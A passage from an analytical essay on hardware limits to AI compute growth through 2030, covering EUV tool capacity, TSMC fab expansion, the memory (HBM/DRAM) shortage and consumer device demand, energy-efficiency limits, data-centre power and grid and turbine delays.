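75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

A fab therefore needs 2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools to produce the chips for one gigawatt in a year. Patel rounds this up to 3.5.

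Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools in March 2026. Patel expected ASML to ship 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 in 2030, bringing the total to about 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could supply about 200 gigawatts of new capacity a year. OpenAI's target of a gigawatt a week would take about a quarter of this, which Patel considers reasonable.

The EUV tools needed to make chips for one gigawatt of AI capacity a year cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion by Patel's estimate. Buyers of compute could easily pay more for the tools, but Patel doubts that ASML and its suppliers could expand much faster even with more money.

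### Two hundred gigawatts in H100-equivalents

A limit on wafers is easier to compare with forecasts in H100-equivalents, because the compute in each gigawatt changes as chips become more efficient.

The four designers used about 400,000 of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers in 2025, or 12%. Companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, or about 32 per wafer, which matches the TPUv7 figures above. Two hundred gigawatts of Rubin capacity would need 11 million N3 wafers a year, or about 350 million H100-equivalents at 32 per wafer.

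If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would pass 350 million in 2029. So with the chips of 2025, limited lithography capacity would end this trend in 2029 even if every EUV tool in the world were used for AI. Sales that rose from 33 million in 2026 to 350 million in 2030 would grow 1.8-fold a year.

Better chips could make up the difference if compute per wafer rose by about 40% a year. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its chips every two years while raising the price by 50% to 100%. Performance per dollar therefore roughly doubles every two years, or grows about 40% a year. If prices roughly follow the amount of silicon in each chip, compute per wafer is growing about fast enough. But part of the gain comes from using lower-precision numbers, and a count of 8-bit operations doesn't capture that part.

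### Testing the assumptions

The ceiling is proportional to the number of tools, their speed and AI's share of their time. The table starts from the unrounded result of 207 gigawatts and changes one of Patel's assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Ceiling in 2030 (gigawatts a year) |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures: 700 tools, 75 wafers an hour, all for AI | 207 |
| The 100 tools shipped during 2030 arrive too late to count | 177 |
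| ASML ships 110 tools a year from 2028 | 223 |
| ASML's output grows 30% a year until 2030 | 255 |
| Every tool runs 13% faster | 234 |
| Every tool runs at ASML's current rating of 230 wafers an hour | 635 |
| AI gets half of the tools' time | 103 |

#### The number of tools

ASML has raised its plans several times since Patel's interview. In April, ASML (2026) expected to ship at least 60 standard EUV tools in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) expected about 65 in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and was looking into a further 30% increase for 2028. That would mean about 110 tools in 2028, which Patel did not expect until the end of the decade.

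Sterling and Vifflin (2026) wrote in the Reuters article *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* that the July plan might calm worries about a production bottleneck. But on ASML's October earnings call (*Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026), chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that the two planned increases of 30% would not meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to add more capacity, especially from 2028. Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

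Much of this depends on ASML's suppliers. Patel counts more than 10,000, including the suppliers' own suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the roughly 18 mirrors in each tool, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people there work on them. According to SemiWiki, ASML was working with Zeiss in April to increase output.

Patel seems to have underestimated how quickly ASML would expand, but faster expansion doesn't raise the ceiling much. Even if ASML's output kept growing 30% a year until 2030, chipmakers would have only about 860 tools that year instead of 700, because they already own, or will receive by 2027, so many of the tools they will be using.

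#### The speed of the tools

ASML rates its current main model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's 75. Most of the difference is probably because many layers need more light than the rating assumes and older tools are slower. Using ASML's rating would raise the ceiling to 635 gigawatts, so the assumed number of wafers per hour matters more than any other assumption.

Output in 2025 allows a rough check of these speeds. Chipmakers produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers, which needed at most 70 million EUV passes at 20 passes each. At the rated speed, 250 tools could have done more than 450 million. Memory makers also use EUV, but if customers had that much spare capacity, they probably wouldn't be asking ASML for more tools "every single day", as Fouquet put it. At Patel's speed, the same tools could have done about 150 million passes, which seems much more realistic.

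The tools are getting faster, though. ASML will introduce a model rated at 260 wafers an hour in 2027, in small numbers at first, and expects to reach 330 by 2031 with a more powerful light source. Patel deliberately left such improvements out. If real speeds rise in line with the ratings, the 2027 model will be 13% faster than today's. ASML also sells upgrades for tools already in fabs. Many are mainly software, so installing them takes little machine time and raises output at once. In the third quarter of 2026, strong demand for upgrades helped push ASML's revenue from installed tools €400 million above its forecast.

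ASML's newest type of lithography machine, High NA, prints finer detail. According to ASML, chipmakers expect it to replace three EUV masks with one in some cases, which would mean fewer passes through the machine. Intel already uses High NA in production and Samsung plans to from 2028, but TSMC will wait until about 2030, so it can't do much for AI processors before then.

#### Older processes

Fabs can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV by using older lithography machines several times for each fine layer, as Chinese manufacturers do. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Patel's interviewer pointed out that Nvidia's later Blackwell chips were only about three times as fast on this measure.

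Patel thinks the practical gap is much larger. Developers run large models across many chips (DeepSeek used 160 to serve one model), and data moves far more slowly between chips than within them. Smaller transistors let designers fit more of the work on each chip. Patel estimates that Blackwell is about 20 times faster than Hopper for some models generating 100 tokens a second, a far larger gap than their difference in arithmetic speed. But Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so Blackwell's advantage comes mostly from better design and networking, and a new 7-nanometre chip could use some of those improvements.

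Patel accepts that companies may return to 7-nanometre fabs if compute becomes valuable enough, although this would cost more and use more power. The 5-nanometre family is more practical, and the makers of advanced chips are already adding capacity for it as well as for N3. 5-nanometre production still needs EUV machines, so it relieves the shortage of N3 wafers more than the shortage of machines.

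#### Other users

AI won't get every EUV tool, because other chips need them too. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that high-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%. High-performance computing includes ordinary server and PC processors as well as AI chips. Memory makers also need EUV for products other than HBM.

If AI gets half of the lithography machines' time in 2030, the ceiling falls to about 100 gigawatts, or 175 million H100-equivalents with 2025 chips. Sales would then grow about 1.5-fold a year from 2026. If compute per wafer also rises 40% a year, the growth rate would be about 2.1-fold. Faster expansion at ASML and a 13% gain in speed would raise it to about 2.3-fold. Lithography could therefore slow compute growth somewhat from its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, but is unlikely to stop it before 2030.

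### TSMC's expansion

Even with enough EUV tools, 200 gigawatts a year would need over 900,000 N3 wafers a month, more than three times the world's 2025 output of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. Patel notes that no company yet makes a million wafers a month on any single process.

TSMC is now building on a much larger scale. It plans 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and another five or six abroad. In Arizona, it has finished the building for its second fab and is installing machines, with production due in the third quarter of 2027. In October it announced an additional N3 fab in Tainan, which should begin volume production in the first half of 2028. That would be at most 20 months after the announcement, faster than Patel's estimate of two to three years, although TSMC may have started preparing earlier. TSMC also expects to double its output of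 N2 wafers in 2027.

TSMC will spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's total spending for the previous three years at about $100 billion. TSMC has not given a figure for 2027, but 张 cites an average forecast of $75 billion from analysts surveyed by Bloomberg. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. Customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, and Wei could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink.

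TSMC has a financial incentive to build more fabs. Its fabs outside Taiwan have higher costs, and it expects them to reduce its margins for several years. But its gross margin was 66% in the third quarter of 2026, so production cost only about a third of the selling price. New fabs can therefore make money even if they cost considerably more to run than existing ones. In this respect TSMC is more like the polysilicon makers of 2008 than the American utilities of the 1970s.

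TSMC and ASML have more reason to fear overbuilding. Patel says that chip suppliers remember earlier booms and busts, and that each company in the supply chain tends to build somewhat less than its customers say they need. A fab that opens in 2029 will pay off only if demand is still strong in the 2030s.

None of these constraints is a hard limit, because packaging gets around the maximum die size, TSMC can build more fabs, and ASML can build more tools. But for some years, lead times will have much the same effect as a hard limit. Until about 2028, the supply of advanced wafers depends almost entirely on fabs that TSMC has already built or started. Decisions in 2026 and 2027 can still change the supply in 2029 and 2030. For later years, TSMC and ASML have time to expand much further if they believe demand will last.

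## Memory chips

Every accelerator needs memory as well as a processor, and different companies make the two. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States control 95% of the global memory supply, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. AI companies now buy so much memory that phones and PCs have become more expensive.

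### Why generating text needs fast memory

A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in the accelerator's memory. To produce each token, the accelerator has to read every weight the model uses for that token. It also has to read the KV cache, which stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, that each layer of the model has computed for every token so far. The cache saves the accelerator from recomputing these lists for each new token, but it grows with the length of the text.

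Suppose a model uses 50 billion weights per token and stores each in one byte. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires 50 gigabytes of reading and 100 billion operations. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second and performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

reading: (50 × 10⁹) / (3.35 × 10¹²) = 15 milliseconds

arithmetic: (100 × 10⁹) / (2 × 10¹⁵) = 0.05 milliseconds

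If the chip processed one request at a time, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators therefore process many requests together, reading each weight once and using it for all of them. But every request has its own KV cache. If the model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token, the cache takes 0.16 megabytes per token. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, of which 30 are left for caches.

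| Text per request | KV cache per request | Requests that fit | Tokens per second from the whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.16 GB | 183 | about 7,700 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1.6 GB | 18 | about 760 |
| 100,000 tokens | 16 GB | 1 | about 50 |

Real systems do much better than this by spreading a model over many chips and compressing the cache, but long texts still need a lot of memory. Patel says SemiAnalysis began warning of a memory shortage in 2024 because reasoning models had just appeared, and these write long passages of intermediate text before they answer.

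### Why HBM takes so much silicon

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. HBM uses the same kind of cell, but its makers stack eight or 12 DRAM dies and run thousands of vertical wires through the silicon to connect them. The stack sits beside the processor. HBM4, the version in Nvidia's Rubin chips, has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as the previous version.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* gives the same ratio. The vertical wires that connect HBM's stacked dies, and the circuits that send data through them, take up space that could have held memory cells. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad connection can ruin the whole stack. As an illustration, suppose an HBM die needs twice the area of an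 ordinary die with the same capacity, and each of 12 layers has a 97% chance of bonding correctly. Then 0.97¹² = 69% of stacks work, and each usable bit takes 2 / 0.69 = 2.9 times the area it would in ordinary DRAM.

Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, whose extra connections need more area, and to rise further with its successor in 2027. Amazon's Trainium3 and one of Google's new TPUs are moving from memory stacks of eight layers to stacks of 12, so each stack has more chances to fail. Nvidia also wants each connection to carry about 11 billion bits a second, and memory makers have struggled to reach that speed without discarding too many chips.

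HBM's share of bits therefore understates its share of factory capacity. The SemiAnalysis figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026. At a ratio of three to one, its share of wafers is

(0.09 × 3) / (0.09 × 3 + 0.91) = 23%

and at four to one it is 28%. AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that HBM and server memory modules together will take 51% of the year's DRAM bits, although some of those modules go into servers that do no AI work.

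### Could accelerators use ordinary DRAM?

Patel's interviewer suggested building accelerators with ordinary DRAM, because the same wafers would yield three to four times as many bits. These accelerators would be slower, but an AI agent that works alone for hours doesn't need to reply instantly. Developers could sell the slower inference at a lower price.

The difficulty is that a chip exchanges data with its memory along its edges, which have limited room. One HBM4 stack occupies about 11 to 13 millimetres of edge and transfers 2,048 bits about 10 billion times a second. DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in current servers and PCs, transfers only 64 to 128 bits over the same length of edge, at most about 8 billion times a second. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes:

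HBM4: 2,048 × 10 billion / 8 = 2.56 terabytes a second

DDR5: 64 to 128 × 8 billion / 8 = 64 to 128 gigabytes a second

HBM4 is 20 to 40 times faster than DDR5 placed along the same edges of an accelerator. Eight HBM4 stacks could deliver the 50 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example in 2.4 milliseconds, while DDR5 would take 49 to 98 milliseconds. This limits a single request to about 400 tokens a second with HBM4 and 10 to 20 with DDR5. Ten tokens a second is still faster than most people read, so the DDR5 accelerator would be usable.

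Patel doubts that anyone would want it. Anthropic could already cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model to a quarter or a fifth by running it at about half speed on chips with HBM, but it hasn't. The customers who pay most for tokens usually care about time too, and a task that takes hours would stretch to a day. Patel's doubt seems a little too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold half-price processing for requests that can wait up to 24 hours.

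The physical part of the reply is more convincing. With slow memory, most of the expensive arithmetic units wait for data. The extra capacity doesn't help much, because serving more requests at once means reading more KV caches through the same slow connection. Patel therefore compares the two kinds of memory by bandwidth per wafer rather than bits per wafer. A 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack delivers about 71 gigabytes a second for each gigabyte it holds, while a 16-gigabyte DDR5 module delivers about four. An HBM4 wafer therefore provides more than four times the bandwidth of a DDR5 wafer, even if the DDR5 wafer yields four times as many bits.

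Ordinary DRAM works better as an addition to HBM. For example, while an agent waits for a web search, the operator can move the agent's KV cache to cheaper memory and fetch it back later. Each CPU in Nvidia's Rubin systems has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as in the previous generation. AI therefore increases demand for both kinds of memory.

### Prices since 2025

Large customers buy memory at contract prices negotiated with the makers. TrendForce estimates that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and will rise about 270% in 2026. Together, that would be a roughly sixfold increase in 18 months (1.64 × 3.7). In earlier booms, DRAM prices rose at most about 35% in a quarter, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. In the last quarter of 2025, they rose 53% to 58%.

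DRAM makers took in $165.7 billion in all of 2025. They took in more than $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Yicai's *北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Gartner (2026) expects memory of all kinds to make up 54% of global chip revenue in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier.

TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) puts the memory shortfall at only 1% to 2% in 2026, with a wider gap in 2027. The 2026 figure is the shortfall that remained after prices soared and many phone and PC buyers dropped out. It would have been much larger at mid-2025 prices.

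DRAM price rises are now slowing. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, which add up to a further rise of 8% to 31% over the year. Nearly half of DRAM purchases fall under long-term contracts with price ceilings, and phone and PC makers can't afford to pay much more.

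HBM prices are lagging behind those of ordinary DRAM because buyers had fixed them in earlier contracts. By March 2026, ordinary DRAM had therefore become about as profitable as HBM, or more so. Makers no longer had a financial reason to switch more wafers to HBM, and Chiam and colleagues expected AI companies to have to offer more in the next round of negotiations. TrendForce now thinks HBM contract prices could rise 70% to 140% in 2027. Its forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 equals about $7,000 to $13,000 for the 288 gigabytes in one Rubin accelerator.

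### How much of the AI budget goes on memory

In March 2026, Patel said that memory made up half the cost of an accelerator and about 30% of Big Tech's capital spending. In August, TrendForce estimated that memory would account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. With 2025 spending set to 100, these forecasts imply the following.

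| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Cloud companies' spending would rise 50% in 2027, but they would have 9% less for processors, buildings and power equipment. That would severely limit the growth of compute.

The 68% is hard to reconcile with other forecasts, however. It implies that cloud companies will spend 2.2 times as much on memory in 2027 as in 2026, while Gartner, also in August, expected the world's memory revenue to grow only 28%. If cloud companies accounted for half of that revenue in 2026, their share would rise to 84% in 2027, and all other customers would have to cut their spending by about 60%. TrendForce may be counting the mark-ups that Nvidia and others charge on the memory in their products, or its figure may be too high. Even a much smaller increase would mean that part of the growth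 in AI spending pays for more expensive memory and adds no compute.

Cloud companies could also order systems with less memory. TrendForce mentions smaller server modules, less HBM per accelerator, and chips with a model wired permanently into the silicon.

### How expensive phones free memory for AI

Patel believes an iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of DRAM. This memory cost Apple around $50 at the old price of $3 to $4 per gigabyte, and costs about $150 at $12. Flash memory, which stores files, has also become more expensive and brings the total increase to perhaps $150 per phone. Apple can absorb some of this increase on a $1,000 phone or pass it on to buyers. A $150 phone with 4 gigabytes would cost its maker $34 more for DRAM alone, which is probably more than the maker's profit. Cheap phones therefore disappear from the market first, and the memory makers sell the DRAM to AI companies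 instead.

SemiAnalysis estimated how much DRAM this could free up. The last column of the table shows the equivalent amount of HBM, assuming HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit.

| Cut in consumer shipments | DRAM released (billion gigabits) | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | Possible increase in HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | about 3% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 27.7 | about 7% | 20–27% |
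| 50% | 55.4 | about 14% | 40–53% |

Chiam and colleagues note that a 25% cut in shipments would release DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. That comparison is in bits, and the same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM. They forecast a 10% to 15% fall in shipments, which they thought was too small to change the balance much, and they believed memory makers had already planned for it. The scenarios also imply that consumer devices use about 28% of DRAM. Patel said in the interview that these devices used more than half of all memory, which would make this source of supply look much bigger than it is.

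So far consumer sales have fallen about as much as SemiAnalysis expected. Phone shipments fell a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) by IDC, a market research firm. In its December forecasts, IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026, to roughly 1.09 billion, and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). It expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% to 255 million and then 11.2% to 227 million, the fewest since 2005. Partly because cheap models are leaving the market, IDC also expects the average phone to cost 28.7% more in 2026 than in 2025. A further increase of 16.5% would bring the average to $682 in 2027.

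These are large falls, but in March Patel had expected much larger ones, with phone sales of 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027.

Almost all of the lost phone sales are of cheap phones. IDC expects sales of about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Sales of phones above $200 would rise slightly, from about 740 million to 770 million, partly because price increases push some models above that price. Cheap phones contain little memory, so losing them frees less of it than the fall in shipments suggests. IDC's figures imply that shipments will fall by about 314 million phones and 69 million PCs between 2025 and 2027. At 4 gigabytes per phone and 16 per PC, that frees about 19 billion gigabits, or 5% of 2026 DRAM demand. As with the N3 wafers in phones, AI companies can use this supply only once.

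### Why memory makers built so little

There was a glut of memory in early 2023, with 31 weeks' worth unsold, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*. Memory makers lost money that year, and Patel says they had built no new factories for three to four years when the shortage arrived. Stocks returned to normal in 2024, but prices took about another year to reflect the demand from AI, and the makers took three to six months more to start building. A memory factory takes two years to build, so a company that waited for prices to rise could not have much new output before late 2027.

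Even then, memory makers responded cautiously at first. In November 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected SK Hynix to raise its spending on DRAM by 17% in 2026 and Samsung by 11%, to about $20 billion each. Neither had much cleanroom space left for new machines, and Micron would have none until its new Idaho factory opened, in 2027 at the earliest. IDC (2026) also blames the makers' deliberate choice to put profit ahead of volume.

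Memory makers are now held back by a lack of factory space rather than money. The industry's DRAM revenue in a single quarter of 2026 was nearly five times what Samsung and SK Hynix together had planned to spend in the whole year. The supply of EUV tools isn't the main problem yet, because the makers have nowhere to put more of them. Micron has bought an existing factory in Taiwan from a maker of older types of chips. Electronics companies have proposed converting other chipmakers' factories to memory, but Patel says this can't be done quickly because memory and processors need different machines.

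Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new factories in South Korea over the coming years. TrendForce expects several new factories to increase production in the second half of 2027, but not to deliver large quantities of chips until 2028. The flash memory shortage should ease in late 2027, before the DRAM shortage does.

### How much compute the new factories allow

Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026) forecasts that DRAM capacity will grow 50% from 2026 to 2028, more than six months sooner than Counterpoint had previously expected. HBM takes about 23% of 2026 capacity.

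If the computing power of new AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow 6.25-fold over the two years. With the same amount of HBM per unit of computing power, HBM would need 144 of the 150. That would leave almost nothing for phones, PCs or the ordinary memory in AI servers, so growth would have to slow before then.

But new accelerators need less memory for the same performance. Rubin has 50% more HBM than Blackwell, and Patel estimates that Nvidia at least triples performance with each generation, so HBM per unit of performance falls by half or more. If the whole industry matched this reduction between 2026 and 2028, HBM would need only 72 of the 150. That would leave 78 for everything else, about the same as in 2026.

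The result is sensitive to chip design. Newer DRAM processes fit more bits on each wafer, but HBM4 takes more wafer area per bit, and Nvidia's next design, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much HBM as Rubin. Most of the new capacity also arrives near the end of the two years, and TrendForce expects the supply of HBM and server DRAM to grow only 27% in 2027. Memory is therefore more likely than lithography to slow the growth of compute in 2027, but it may no longer do so in 2028.

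### Shortage until 2030, or a glut by 2028?

SK Hynix's chief executive has warned of the worst memory shortage in history and said that demand would outpace supply by 2030 even with new factories. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, and Intel's chief executive expected none before 2028. TechInsights calls the undersupply chronic rather than cyclical.

Others expect the boom to end in a bust, as earlier ones did. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that a rally in memory stocks had stalled because investors had begun to worry about oversupply. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), a CSIS analysis from September, points to the risk of future overcapacity. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, told Fortune (2026) that the boom looks like every earlier one, only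 bigger. *Micron's massive profits are a guarantee of trouble* (Bryant, 2026) also predicts that the makers' extraordinary profits will end badly.

Several of these parties have a stake in whether people expect a shortage or a glut. SK Hynix benefits if customers expect scarcity until 2030, because they are then more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. Fear of a glut can benefit the makers too, because it gives them a reason to build slowly and keep prices high. Buyers can use talk of a glut in negotiations. Apple, however, has reason to stress the shortage, because it wants permission to use Chinese memory chips. CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, already ranks fourth in the world, but the Pentagon lists it as a company with links to China's military. According to CSIS, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose letting Chinese suppliers in and say government intervention would distort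 the market.

Most warnings of a glut concern 2028 or later, so the forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Unless AI companies sharply cut their orders, a shortage through 2027 is close to certain, because the factories that could end it aren't ready. Such cuts are possible. TrendForce notes that some cloud companies already spend more cash than they bring in, and that high memory prices could affect their plans. After 2027, the outcome depends on whether AI demand grows faster than the new capacity, and the memory makers' own statements are poor evidence of whether it will.

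A glut would help AI companies at first, because memory would become cheap and stop limiting the production of accelerators. It could also cause the next shortage, as the glut of 2023 helped cause the current one.

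## Electric power and data centres

An accelerator can't run until a data centre can power it. Waiting for power plants, grid connections and permits will delay AI companies long before the physical minimum energy per operation limits them.

### The minimum energy for a calculation

A bit is either 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever its previous value, so two possible states become one, and the lost information has to leave the chip as heat. Landauer's bound gives the least heat per erased bit:

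E = k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

No ordinary chip could close the whole gap between Landauer's minimum and the energy an H100 uses. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that a transistor needs at least ten times that minimum to switch reliably, and that even a 4-bit multiplication takes 30 or more switches.

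Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explored this idea, called reversible computing, motivated by its estimate that chips would reach the limit within 15 to 60 years. At the time, the long-run trend was a doubling of energy efficiency every 1.57 years. Ho and colleagues cite a longer doubling time of 2.7 years since 2000, which puts the limit further away.

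### How much more efficient today's chips can become

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, and they lose energy mainly in switching transistors and charging the wires between them. Ho and colleagues added the two:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat released when one transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch per operation. One wire is charged for each of them. C is a wire's capacitance per metre, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. Nobody knows how far engineers can push these quantities, so Ho and colleagues gave each a wide range (such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for V, which is about 0.7 today) and repeatedly drew random values.

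The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. This estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation), which gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

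In *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that the efficiency of leading AI chips improves 40% a year. At that rate, chips would take about 16 years (ln 207 / ln 1.4) to improve 207-fold and reach the limit. Measured from the H100 in 2023, that would be about 2039, or 2034 at the pessimistic end.

Some newer work puts the limit much closer. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a floor of about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, less than a third of what an H100 uses for an 8-bit operation. It cites Ho and colleagues in support, but their estimate works out at about 3 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) also treats 1 to 100 femtojoules as a target for devices beyond digital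 CMOS. Both papers argue for new kinds of hardware, which creates some incentive to stress the limits of current hardware.

Ho and colleagues may also be too optimistic because they mostly counted the wires inside the arithmetic units. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that moving data can take more energy than the arithmetic. By Ho and colleagues' figures, reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5,000 femtojoules and a 16-bit operation about 150, so reading a one-byte weight uses as much energy as about 270 operations. Processing many requests together therefore saves electricity as well as time.

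### Colossus 2 and the size of a gigawatt

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, was the largest in operation in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, the capacity needed for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other losses typically add 20% to 40% at peak. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the average electricity use of the city of San Diego at about 800 megawatts.

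On 27 November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts. The revision put Colossus 2 back ahead of New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic and had led the early November ranking with 1,037 megawatts. A revision of this size is unsurprising, because Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The table uses the latest figures from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). The last column is each site's power divided by its peak number of 8-bit operations per second.

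| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents (millions) | H100-equivalents per gigawatt (millions) | Femtojoules per 8-bit operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 420 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Google Fort Wayne | 173 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 230 |
| Meta Hyperion (when complete) | 2,064 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 200 |
| Google Cedar Rapids (when complete) | 582 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 120 |

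Colossus 2 uses more energy per operation than an H100 chip alone because its total includes networking and other server equipment. The planned sites would get two to four times as much compute from each gigawatt. Cedar Rapids would come very close to the supposed floor of 100 femtojoules per operation, even with all its equipment included. That floor is too high unless efficiency stops improving almost immediately.

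### What electricity costs a buyer

One gigawatt used continuously for a year, at a typical price of $60 a megawatt-hour, costs:

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $60 = $526 million

In Patel's interview, a gigawatt of AI capacity rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year. Electricity makes up about 5% of the rent, or up to 7% with cooling and transmission losses. If the price of electricity tripled, the buyer would pay another $1.05 billion a year, or 8% to 11% of the rent. Patel gives a similar example for a single H100, which costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run. Doubling the price of power would raise this to about $1.50.

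Delay costs much more than electricity. Leaving a gigawatt of chips idle for a year means losing $10 billion to $13 billion in rent, enough to buy their electricity for 19 to 25 years. A company with chips ready to install should therefore accept almost any realistic power price to start a year earlier.

Buyers can afford expensive power plants for the same reason. Patel adds 20% to 30% for losses between the plant and the chips. Grid operators also want about 20% spare capacity, and they count on only about 90% of each turbine's rated output. A gigawatt of chips then needs:

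1.25 × 1.2 / 0.9 = 1.67 gigawatts of power plants

Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, puts the cost of new combined-cycle gas plants at nearly $2,800 a kilowatt, three times the 2021 level. Combined-cycle plants use the turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity, which makes them the most efficient gas plants. Building 1.67 gigawatts at that price would cost $4.7 billion, which would add about 12% to the roughly $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 cost.

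Electricity could become a larger share of the cost of compute if chip prices fell faster than chips' energy use. Ho and colleagues warn that energy would then set a minimum price for compute, however cheap the hardware. At present, chip performance per dollar and per joule both improve by roughly 40% a year, so electricity's share should stay about the same.

### The wait for grid connections and turbines

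A data centre takes one to three years to build, but the grid infrastructure to supply it can take five to 15 years (Mercer, 2026, *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*). The longest waits are for new infrastructure, while a site near a power line with spare capacity can connect sooner. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States already has enough electricity for its data centres and that the difficulty is getting it to them.

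Many developers have turned to gas turbines instead. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make more than 70% of them, and all three have long order backlogs. Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts under contract in the summer of 2026, with deliveries stretching into 2031. In October 2025, the company had reported 62 gigawatts (GE Vernova, 2025). Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts and a wait of about three years, and Mitsubishi had up to 35 gigawatts of large turbines on order.

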